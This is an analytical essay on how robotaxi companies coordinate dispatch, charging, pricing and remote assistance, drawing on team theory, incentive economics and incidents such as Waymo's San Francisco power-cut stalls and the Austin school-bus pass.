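A higher fare cannot bring more robotaxis onto the road once the whole fleet is out, but robotaxis also don't go home when earnings fall. One of the two causes of collapse in the wild goose chase therefore seems to disappear, though batteries may bring it back. In the table above, the fleet with 36 idle cars completes its 192 trips with 64 cars on the move, while the fleet with 4 idle cars needs 96, which means 50% more driving for the same number of trips. The batteries run down sooner, more cars leave to charge, and L shrinks just as it does when drivers give up.

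A robotaxi company also loses the information in drivers' refusals. DiDi's software estimates how likely each pairing is to end in a completed trip, because drivers and riders both turn trips down, and it discards the unlikely ones. A driver may refuse because the pickup is too far, the tank is nearly empty, or a parade has closed the street. A robotaxi goes wherever dispatch sends it, unless another component has already passed on this information. Riders can still cancel, and in the Manhattan data they did so more often than drivers, but they are reacting to the wait and don't know the state of the battery.

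Waiting also has drawbacks, because a robotaxi without a rider has to park somewhere legal, return to a depot or keep driving, as the empty cars that circled in Atlanta did.

Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider aboard. Robotaxis are not unusual in this respect, since Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, cites earlier research that put the empty share for conventional ride-hailing at more than 40%. Abdelhalim also divided Waymo's empty miles from August 2023 to December 2025 into two kinds. The share driven on the way to a confirmed pickup fell slowly as the service grew, which fits the argument that a denser fleet is closer to its riders. The share driven while repositioning or waiting for a request fluctuated without a trend.

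The gap between one trip and the next shrank to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, against an average of 28.6 minutes for the whole period. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8. Hubbard's figures for the third quarter of 2026 work out at 3.9, which means much of that improvement has since been lost. A larger fleet makes pickups shorter, but these figures show little sign that it makes repositioning more efficient.

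### When a car should go to charge

*Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) estimates that a Waymo Jaguar driving continuously in a city would empty its battery in about six hours. A depot visit to recharge, including cleaning and checks, takes the car away from riders for around an hour. Some cars therefore have to charge during the evening rush, and the company has to choose which ones.

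Keeping each car working until its battery reaches a safe minimum, say 20%, can leave it far from a depot when it needs to charge. A car with 30% left in a quiet district near the depot could charge cheaply now. If it takes another rider across town instead, it may reach 20% on the far side of the city and have to drive back empty.

Afèche and colleagues model a fleet in which every car has a location and a battery level. After each trip, the company can let the car wait for another rider, move it empty to another district or send it to the depot to charge. They prove that the most profitable policy sets a battery threshold for each district. Cars below the threshold go to charge, or at least never move empty to another district, and cars above it stay in service. The threshold is higher where the depot is close and riders are few, because charging a car early there loses the company little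 money.

Where to send the remaining cars depends on the shadow price of battery charge in each district, which is the value of one more unit of charge there. This value is higher far from the depot, because a car with plenty of charge can stay for several trips before the long drive back, while a nearly empty car would have to leave almost at once. Cars with little charge should therefore go to districts near the depot, and fully charged cars to the distant ones.

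They applied the model to 2025 trip records for ride-hailing in Manhattan, with 7,000 cars, 64 zones and a single depot in Queens. Compared with a policy that ignores battery levels until a car reaches the minimum, the best policy raised profit by at least 10.5% at peak hours, or about $13,000 an hour, and by at least 30.1% in the early morning. Two crude rules together captured 83% of the difference between the best policy and a close approximation of the one that ignores batteries. Most of that came from keeping cars with low batteries away from districts where charge is valuable. Sending cars to charge early achieved much less by itself.

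These gains are not comparable with the much smaller gain of about 1% from learned dispatch. Lyft and DiDi measured their improvement in real cities, against software they had refined for years. The 10.5% is a calculated improvement over a policy chosen because it ignores the battery, and a real company may already do better than that policy.

Chargers limit what any policy can achieve. When the depot could charge fewer than about 13% of the cars at once, the best policy no longer included early charging, because cars that had reached the minimum battery level filled every place. At that limit, 4.5% of the fleet stood unused while the chargers were full, and buying more cars would not have added any trips. This may matter to companies that plan to double their fleets in a year, since building a depot probably takes longer than getting a car delivered.

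The model treats fares and demand as fixed, and it assumes that each rider gets a car already in the same district, which rules out long pickups. Castillo and colleagues' model includes long pickups but not batteries. Neither model covers a busy evening on which a low fare causes long pickups, the pickups drain the batteries, and the chargers fill up. Both also take trip duration as given, so neither accounts for traffic jams.

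### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

On the evening of 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks show filled the roads around the Presidio, a large park at the northern edge of San Francisco, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck there. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Popa (2026) also reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic. Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to clear them, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

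The components could have produced this together. A demand forecast is designed to detect events like a crowd going home, so repositioning and dispatch could both have sent cars towards it. Dispatch and charging also rely on travel times from routing, which can become wrong within minutes in a jam. A car due at a charger in 40 minutes might still be in the park two hours later. Once one car stops dead in a lane, the cars behind it take longer to get out and use more of their charge.

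The location would not have helped. Afèche and colleagues note that Waymo's San Francisco service has relied mainly on one depot in the south-east of the city, across town from the Presidio. By their reasoning, only cars with plenty of charge should go that far from a depot. Their Manhattan calculation treats 60% of a battery as six hours of driving, so a 20% reserve would last about two hours, and probably longer in a car that is mostly standing still. If Waymo kept a reserve of that size, a jam lasting several hours could have used it up, and a shorter one could have drained cars that arrived with little charge.

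It is not publicly known which of these happened. The news reports agree that dozens of cars were stuck and that some lost power. Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its normal operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. That explains why the cars were stuck, but not why any of them had too little charge to get through the congestion. The entry relies on press reports and doesn't link to any regulator or court documents.

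The reports also differ on whether the gridlock drained the cars or the dead cars caused the gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco describes cars caught in heavy traffic, some of which then lost power. Trock blames the dead cars for the gridlock, but elsewhere writes that they "apparently" drained their batteries while trying to get through it. Both could be true if the crowd started the jam and the dead cars prolonged it. The accounts do not establish how many cars ran out, how much charge they had when they reached the area, or whether dispatch kept sending cars there after traffic had stopped.

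Without those facts, at least three explanations remain possible. The charging system may have left some cars with too little battery charge for a holiday evening. Dispatch may have kept assigning cars to the area because the travel times it received were out of date. Or each component may have worked as its engineers intended, but the jam lasted longer than they had planned for. Waymo could probably narrow this down from its records, starting with the battery level of each car as it entered the area.

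## How a company's purpose becomes goals and limits for each component

On 4 July every component may have met its own targets while dozens of cars were stuck in a jam. To avoid this, a company has to turn its governing purpose into instructions that each component can follow. It can do so in three ways.

The company can write part of the purpose into a component's objective, which is the quantity its software is built to maximise or minimise. Lyft did this when it added the value of a trip's end point to the fare in its dispatch objective, so that cars would end up where later riders needed them. The company can also set a limit that the component may not cross, whatever the gain. When California closed its freeways to Waymo's cars, routing had to avoid freeways however long the detour. Finally, the company can leave part of the purpose to the people who supervise the component. Pricing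 software might have no rule about emergencies, but a manager who sees fares rising during an evacuation can cap them.

An objective influences every decision a component makes, but it can include only what the company measures. A limit is easier to check, but it doesn't help the component choose among the permitted options. Supervisors can respond to events that no engineer foresaw if they notice in time. They can also change the rules through planning, but this is too slow to affect individual decisions.

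*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides delegating to an AI system into three steps: working out what one wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to turn it into suitable actions. Each step can go wrong. For example, Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe worked as programmed but not as the company would have wanted.

### Team theory: one goal, different information

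Even if every component has the company's own goal, the components still have different information. The economist Jacob Marschak began to study this problem in the 1950s, and his *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) called the team a particularly simple form of organisation. He and Roy Radner developed the theory in a 1972 book. According to *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), that book defined a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests. Radner (2018) adds that the members control different decisions and may base them on different information.

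Software can fit that definition, though few groups of people do. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) gives the example of a systems engineer who programs a set of computers to run several production units. The computers have too little communication capacity to share all their information, and the engineer has to choose each computer's rule in advance. *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) states the condition that no decision can depend on information the decision-maker doesn't have.

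Arrow works through a case in which each manager knows the supply of only one resource, and a joint product needs equal amounts of every resource. In a robotaxi version, one component might control cars and another might control parking bays beside a stadium. A ride home from the stadium needs one car and one bay, and earns $10. A car kept for ordinary riders earns $3, and a bay kept for charging is worth $3. Each evening, each component has between 0 and 100 units, with every number equally likely, and must decide how many to commit to stadium rides without knowing the other's number. A committed car with no matching bay earns nothing.

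If the components could share their numbers, both would commit the smaller of the two, and the company would earn about $433 on an average evening. Arrow proves that without that information, the best rule is for each component to commit everything it has up to a fixed ceiling, the same for both, and keep the rest for other uses. In this example the ceiling is 40. Each component has a 60% chance of having a 40th unit, so the chance that both do is 36%, and the 40th pair brings in an expected 0.36 × $10 = $3.60. Committing those units gives up an expected 2 × 0.6 × $3, which is also $3.60, so a higher ceiling would reduce earnings.

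With these ceilings the company earns about $369 an evening, compared with $300 if it offers no stadium rides. A data link between the two components would add at most $64 an evening, so the company should build one only if it costs less than that.

The two ceilings have to be chosen together, because components that pursue a shared purpose perfectly can still coordinate badly. Suppose two groups of engineers tune the components separately, starting with no ceilings and each treating the other's rule as fixed. Committing another car then looks worthwhile as long as the chance of a matching bay is above 30%, because 0.3 × $10 is $3. Both groups settle on a ceiling of 70, which neither can improve on alone, and average earnings drop to about $351. Each group correctly works out how to maximise the whole company's income given the other's rule, but neither considers lowering both ceilings at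 once, which would free cars and bays together.

### A price for remote assistance

One component can often take account of another's shortage without a full exchange of data, if the company gives it a suitable price.

Suppose a company has 100 trips to route across town every hour. Route A takes 10 minutes but passes roadworks where cars often stop and need remote assistance, which averages 0.5 minutes per trip. Route B takes 12 minutes and uses 0.1 minutes of assistance. The staff can spare 30 minutes of assistance an hour for these trips.

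Routing software that minimises driving time would send every trip along A, which would need 50 minutes of assistance. If x trips take A and the rest take B, the staff's time runs out when

0.5x + 0.1(100 − x) = 30, which gives x = 50.

The company's best option is to send 50 trips along each route, for a total of 1,100 minutes of driving. Unlimited assistance would cut that to 1,000 minutes.

With one more minute of assistance, 2.5 trips could switch from B to A, because each switch uses an extra 0.4 minutes. Each switch saves 2 minutes of driving, so the extra minute of assistance is worth 5 minutes of driving. That is its shadow price. The company can now have routing count every assistance minute as 5 driving minutes:

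| Driving minutes charged per assistance minute | Cost of route A | Cost of route B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 13 | 12.6 |

At a price of 5, the routes cost the same, so the routing component no longer gains by overloading the staff, even though it has no data on staffing.

When A and B tie, routing has no reason to send exactly half of the trips each way, so in this simple version the company would also have to specify the split. This is much less of a problem with real trips, because they differ. Suppose that the extra driving time on B varies evenly from 0 to 4 minutes, depending on where the rider is going. At a price of 5, B is the better choice for the 50 trips where it adds less than 2 minutes. If the staff can spare only 20 minutes, 75 trips have to take B, and the price must rise to 7.5. If the staff can spare less than 10 minutes,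 no price is high enough, because sending every trip on B would still use more assistance than there is, and dispatch has to turn riders away. The price therefore has to change with conditions, especially when cars all over a city request help at once.

Economists debating socialist planning proposed a way to find such prices. A central office announces a trial price, and each user of the resource replies with the amount it wants at that price. The office raises the price if requests exceed supply, lowers it if they fall short, and repeats until the two match. A robotaxi company may not have time for many rounds. Groves and Radner calculated what happens if everyone has to act after a single exchange of prices and requests. In their model, the central office does as well with these short messages as it would with each user's complete production data. The percentage lost by not sharing everything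 shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows.

Their proof assumes that each user's output is a quadratic function and that users' circumstances are independent. These assumptions are reasonable for small local variations in traffic but not for a storm, which affects every route. Groves and Radner also found that no single price common to all users makes the best decisions the most profitable ones for each user. In their model, a company that announced a price and let each component maximise its own score would do well, but could do better by programming the decision rules together.

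### Safety as a weighted cost or a hard limit

The routing example contains both a limit, the 30 minutes of assistance, and a weight, the price of 5. They lead to the same routes as long as conditions stay the same. If traffic builds up on B, its extra driving time might vary from 0 to 8 minutes instead of 0 to 4. If the company then keeps the price at 5, only 25 trips take B and the cars need 40 minutes of assistance. If it keeps the limit at 30, 50 trips still take B and the price rises to 10. When saving a resource requires giving up more of something else, such as driving time, a fixed weight lets use of the resource grow, while a fixed limit lets the sacrifice grow.

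Engineers must also choose between a weight and a hard limit for safety. With a weight, the planning component adds the expected harm of each path to its travel time and picks the path with the lowest total. If the company counts a collision as equal to 10 million seconds of delay, the component will choose a path with an extra one-in-a-million chance of a collision if it saves more than 10 seconds. With a hard limit, the component rejects every path above a set level of risk and picks the fastest of the rest.

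Many people object to the weight because it treats injury as something that can be traded against other goals. Under enough time pressure, any finite weight will permit a risk that the company would be ashamed to defend. The number is also hard to choose. Korinek and Balwit make this point about moral duties, which designers can include in a welfare calculation by giving violations a negative weight.

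Replacing the weight with a limit does not avoid the difficulty. No moving car has zero risk, so someone still has to choose a number, and that number implies a trade-off between risk and other goals whether or not anyone calculates it. A limit also ignores differences in risk below it, so the planner would choose a path at 90% of the permitted risk over one at 10% to save a second. Limits can also conflict. When a road worker waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road, a car that may neither cross the centre line nor block the lane has no permitted action.

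Companies often say that safety comes first. Taken literally, this means comparing options by risk and considering travel time only when the risks are equal. Korinek and Balwit mention that no utility function, which scores each outcome with one number, can represent such a strict ranking. The ranking would also be useless in practice. The safest option would usually be to leave the car parked, and travel time would hardly ever affect the choice because two options almost never carry exactly the same risk.

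It is probably better to use weights for ordinary choices and add limits that rarely apply. The limits reduce the damage a badly chosen weight can do, and risk below them still counts. Waymo's validation layer, which can block a path the rest of the system has chosen, is such a limit. But neither weights nor limits that depend on the risk estimate help if the software forecasts no risk, as happened at times in Tempe, because multiplying zero by a larger weight still gives zero. Limits that don't depend on the estimate, such as a lower top speed at night, give some protection against that error.

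A limit also has to reach the component that makes the decision. When one language-model agent writes another's instructions, it may leave the limit out.

### What a component's score leaves out

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how rewarding one task can cause workers to neglect another. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides time between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The worker cares about the total number of hours but not how they are divided. On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to neglect either task and can split the time as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, every hour moved to that task raises the worker's pay at no extra effort, so the worker spends no time on the unmeasured one. An employer that needs both tasks done may do best to offer no bonus. A common example is teachers who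 are paid for test scores and stop teaching whatever the tests leave out.

Optimisation can cause the same shift in software, even though software doesn't get tired or want a bonus. For example, routing software scored only on driving time overloads the assistance staff. Korinek and Balwit argue that giving incentives to a person and designing goals for an AI system are fundamentally the same problem. In practice, though, a company can rarely change what an employee wants, but it can add a missing penalty to a component's score in an afternoon.

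That works only for costs that can be measured. For instance, the data may not show that a rider thinks fares are unfair until the rider has left for a competitor. For people, Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the reward. The software equivalent might be to make the pricing component keep fares within 10% of a standard rate, which gives up some revenue to protect something the score omits. They also found that an employer can gain by putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, which is a reason not to give safety reviews to a team whose bonuses depend on the number of rides.

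### Zillow Offers

In the property industry, the American website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers from 2018 to 2021, which bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. On an earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) said it aimed to be a market maker, not a risk taker, earning money from a steady flow of sales without betting on house prices. But its chief executive, Rich Barton, said this required accurate forecasts of prices three to six months ahead, as Fortune (2021) reported.

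Much of what is publicly known about how Zillow priced houses comes from a shareholders' lawsuit. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises the shareholders' account. An algorithm estimated a house's current value, a pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In early 2021 Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the expert.

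Managers had two targets for the business as a whole. Barton wanted it to buy and sell 5,000 houses a month by 2024. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, described a "guardrail" that limited the profit or loss per house to 2%. In the second quarter of 2021, the average profit was about 5.8%, far above that limit, and purchases were behind schedule. Raising the offers would have seemed to fix both problems, because more owners would sell and the profit on each house would fall.

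According to the shareholders, Zillow did so through a programme called Project Ketchup. Between about June and August 2021, managers added an average of 4% to 8% to the prices produced by the algorithm and the analysts. By a rough calculation, an extra 4% would have reduced a 5.8% profit to 1.8%, inside the guardrail, and an extra 8% would have turned it into a 2.2% loss, just outside it. This calculation assumes house prices kept rising as forecast. Zillow would learn the actual result only when it sold the houses months later.

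The shareholders also say that Zillow tried to recover the money by cutting renovation work and paying less for it. Contractors began to refuse jobs, and unfinished houses piled up. A 2024 court order, reproduced in Zillow's appeal to the Supreme Court (Zillow Group, 2026), records the allegation that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter after the increases. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

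In November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose up to $265 million more in the next quarter. According to the 2024 order, nearly 18,000 houses were involved, so the write-down and expected loss together come to up to about $32,000 per house.

Barton blamed the forecasts, saying that house prices had been far less predictable than the company expected. The shareholders blamed the managers who overrode the prices. Both could be right, because a forecasting error costs more when a company has added several percent to its offers and doubled its purchases. The courts had not decided between the two explanations when Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the shareholders' lawsuit (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle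 investor lawsuit*). The settlement still needs a judge's approval. The manual increases seem less in doubt than their size or effect, since Zillow argued on appeal that it had disclosed them in November 2021.

Zillow also said that limited capacity for renovation and resale had held back its third-quarter sales. Putting a price on that capacity would have helped. As the backlog grew, the shadow price of a contractor's time rose, which should have lowered every offer for a house that needed work. If the allegations are correct, offers went up instead because the people in charge overrode the pricing software to meet the growth target, and so failed to protect the company's wider purpose.

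### The case for leaving goals in conflict

Richard Cyert and James March would probably have found Zillow's situation normal. Their book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes a company as a coalition of people with different goals, such as higher sales, smaller inventories or steadier production. The coalition never combines these goals into one ranking. Each department works on its own problem and aims for an acceptable result rather than the best one. Managers deal with conflicting goals one after another as each becomes urgent, and spare money and time, which Cyert and March called slack, let the company tolerate the inconsistencies. Zillow's summer fits this description fairly well, since managers dealt first with slow purchases, then with renovation costs and finally with losses.

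On this view, team theory starts from a common goal that real companies don't have. Leaving the conflict open also has some merit, because senior managers hear about it when a safety department and a growth department disagree. If an engineer settles the same disagreement by choosing a weight of 5 instead of 8, those managers may never know there was a decision to make.

But the habits that help people tolerate unresolved conflict are harder to maintain in software. Pricing and dispatch act on their conflicting goals simultaneously, thousands of times an hour, so managers can't take the problems one by one. Optimisation also tends to remove slack, such as idle cars and unused battery charge, because it looks like waste until the company needs it. A robotaxi company therefore has more reason than the firms Cyert and March described to settle conflicts in advance, and to record who chose the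 weight given to each goal and why. Their work describes how companies behave, not which rules would best serve a given goal, so it doesn't refute team theory. But it suggests that the "company's goal" in a calculation may be the goal of whichever group of managers had the most influence.

### Whose purpose counts

Even if all of a company's managers agreed, people outside it might not. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The Tempe crash was a failure of direct alignment as well as a harm to others, since Uber did not want its car to hit anyone. Empty driving can be directly aligned but not socially aligned, because the company pays for the electricity and the tyres but not for the time that other road users lose behind its cars. Economists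 call such unpaid effects on others externalities.

Suppose that moving an empty car across town costs the company $1.50, brings in an extra $2 and causes delays that cost other people $1. Repositioning software that works exactly as the company intends will send the car, because the company makes 50 cents, even though the trip leaves everyone together 50 cents worse off. If the city charged $1 for the trip, the software would send the car for an extra $3 but not for $2. This charge is another shadow price, except that a government sets it and the scarce resource is road space. Korinek and Balwit prefer charges to bans when there is too much of an activity but a total ban would be excessive, which seems true of empty miles.

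Korinek and Balwit distinguish between operators that break society's existing rules and new abilities for which there are no rules yet. Driving into a closed work zone breaks an existing rule, but empty driving mostly falls outside the rules because legislators wrote traffic law for cars that always had a driver, whose time made aimless driving expensive. Korinek and Balwit give surveillance as a similar case, since nobody needed a law against watching everyone when watching people took a lot of labour.

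Society does not have one set of goals either. Nearly everyone agrees that cars should not hit pedestrians, but people may disagree about whether shorter waits in outlying districts justify more empty cars on the streets in between. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that a system never contradict the rankings of outcomes that people broadly agree on. Where people disagree, society may let companies choose or may have to settle the dispute through politics. This suggests setting hard limits where people agree, and using charges or company discretion in many of the other cases.

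Governments have usually applied such rules to the operator and relied on it to control its systems. Korinek and Balwit want some rules to apply to the systems directly, in case the operator is careless or cannot make its software behave as intended. They point out that a lending algorithm is easier to check for bias than the separate decisions of many loan officers. An inspector could likewise test how one routing program treats each neighbourhood, which would be nearly impossible with thousands of taxi drivers.

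Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, doubts that anyone can define society's purpose first and encode it afterwards. He notes that the idea of a jaywalker arose only after cars had changed how people used the street, and that self-driving cars will lead to new activities that nobody can fully predict. He also criticises the assumption that engineers can build route planning, vision and other modules separately and combine them into something equivalent to driving. Gilbert's argument does not supply the number a company needs for tonight's charging schedule, but it implies that the number should be provisional and that transport planners and public utility commissions should have a say in revising it, along with the engineers.

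## Remote assistance: people who answer the cars' questions

Remote assistance can fail because there are too few assistants or because an assistant gives a wrong answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's cars to send more questions than its assistants could handle, and cars blocked streets while they waited. About three weeks later, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then drove past it after an assistant gave the car a wrong answer.

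### What a car asks and what it does with the answer

A Waymo car contacts an assistant when its software meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant gets live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of the objects its perception software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene arose. The assistant may then answer a question of fact, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

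Seven companies, including the self-driving truck developer Aurora (2026), gave more detail in letters to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. In its letter, Waymo says that its software also sends questions as an extra check when it could confidently proceed without an answer, and that it resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. The car checks a suggested path against its sensor data and can delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the question, so the assistant may only have to approve it.

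These checks probably protect the car better against a bad path suggested by an assistant than against a wrong answer about the scene. The sensors can measure the space along a path, so the software can detect a cyclist there even if the assistant suggested that route. But the car requests help with which lane the cones close because its software could not work that out, so the software has little to check the answer against.

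Waymo's Event Response Team, a specially trained group in the United States, handles the most complicated cases, which involve collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a pedestrian in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Some cars still need a person to get in and drive. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a Waymo car, switched off the automated driving system with the company's help and drove the car into a garage.

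### What the companies told the Senate

The table combines the companies' letters with figures their staff later gave Senator Markey's office for its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the assistant.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Can an assistant drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
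| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from the Philippines | No, but a tool can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
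| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

Waymo told Markey that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. It also said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although assistants take requests from a shared pool rather than looking after particular cars.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their cars. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, but gives no figures. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but these shares don't show whether there are fewer requests overall. Hubbard's count of stops in California, about 4 for every 100 rides, is only a partial measure for Waymo because it leaves out any question that a car resolves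 while still moving.

Markey's staff criticise Waymo for using assistants abroad, partly because the delay is longer and those assistants hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. The licence may matter when the question is about local traffic law, though Waymo says it trains them on local road rules. The delay seems less important. An extra tenth of a second would be serious for someone steering a car remotely, but Waymo's cars do their own braking, and a person takes much longer than that to look at a scene and reply. Waymo says the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds". Markey had also asked for the worst case, which would have been more useful because the wait for an available assistant has no upper limit.

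Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals began to go dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

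For about five hours the cars had little trouble. In a filing to California's passenger-transport regulator, Waymo (2026) says that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., assistants took longer to reply, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 Lurie, the mayor, texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5:55 it suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

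Waymo at first claimed that the number of stalled cars was confidential, then released it. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people retrieved the car by hand. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it probably counted stops as cars.

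The 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary congestion or by other drivers, so the total overstates how often dark signals stopped the cars. It also doesn't show how long the worst stops lasted. City supervisors asked Waymo at a March hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic, but the company declined to say.

The consequences for emergency crews are better documented. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the hotline delays on the surge in requests too. So the people who knew which cars most urgently needed moving were also waiting for Waymo to answer.

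### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo has not published the number of requests it received that evening, but an example shows how fast a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they clear 40 a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 minutes. Even if arrivals then halve to 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes an hour to clear.

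On an ordinary day, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each send a request every 50 minutes on average would send 20 requests a minute, half of what the same 20 assistants can handle. If the cars run into difficulties independently, chance alone will push arrivals above 40 in a minute about once a month, and the excess will clear almost immediately.

A power cut removes that independence, because every car in the area meets dark signals during the same hours. If each car now sends a request every 17 minutes instead of every 50, about 60 requests arrive each minute. A larger fleet does not solve this, because requests with a common cause grow in step with the number of cars. A growing company may still be tempted to keep fewer spare assistants per car, because the total number of independent requests varies less, relative to its size, as the fleet grows.

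Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspected a problem of this kind before Waymo had explained what happened. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he observed that companies often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests once these exceed their capacity, and warned that poor sorting can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff would explain. He also saw robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco. Freeing them might require answering certain cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

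Suppose ten cars are stuck in a line and all have requested help, with the front car's request last in the queue. If assistants work in order of arrival, their first nine answers free no cars. Answering the front car first means it can move off, and some of the others may then no longer need help. To choose that order, the software that manages requests needs each car's position, which dispatch already has, and a way to estimate which other cars each one is blocking. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a form of triage for operational problems, but did not say whether the triage works this way.

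Smith also asked what a car does while it waits. He argues that if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system has to reach safety by itself. Aurora says that its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if an assistant fails to respond for any reason. Waymo's letter describes pulling over when the connection is lost or unstable. Waymo says that its cars stood at junctions in San Francisco because the assistants were busy, not because of connection problems. A time limit on waiting would cover a backlog too, although a car already stopped at a crowded junction may have nowhere to go.

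A company can also prevent a backlog by putting fewer cars on the road. Zoox says that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. This monitoring lets dispatch account for a shortage of assistants. Waymo kept offering rides for nearly an hour after its assistants began to fall behind. One of its managers told the supervisors that Waymo had not immediately paused the service because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. That is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but not to accept new ones.

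Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would help only if they could start within minutes. In the example above, 10 extra assistants would stop the queue from growing but would not shorten it.

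### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other vehicles to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

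The NTSB has assigned no cause in this account. The event is part of a wider investigation of Waymo cars passing school buses, which continued after a software recall in December 2025. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

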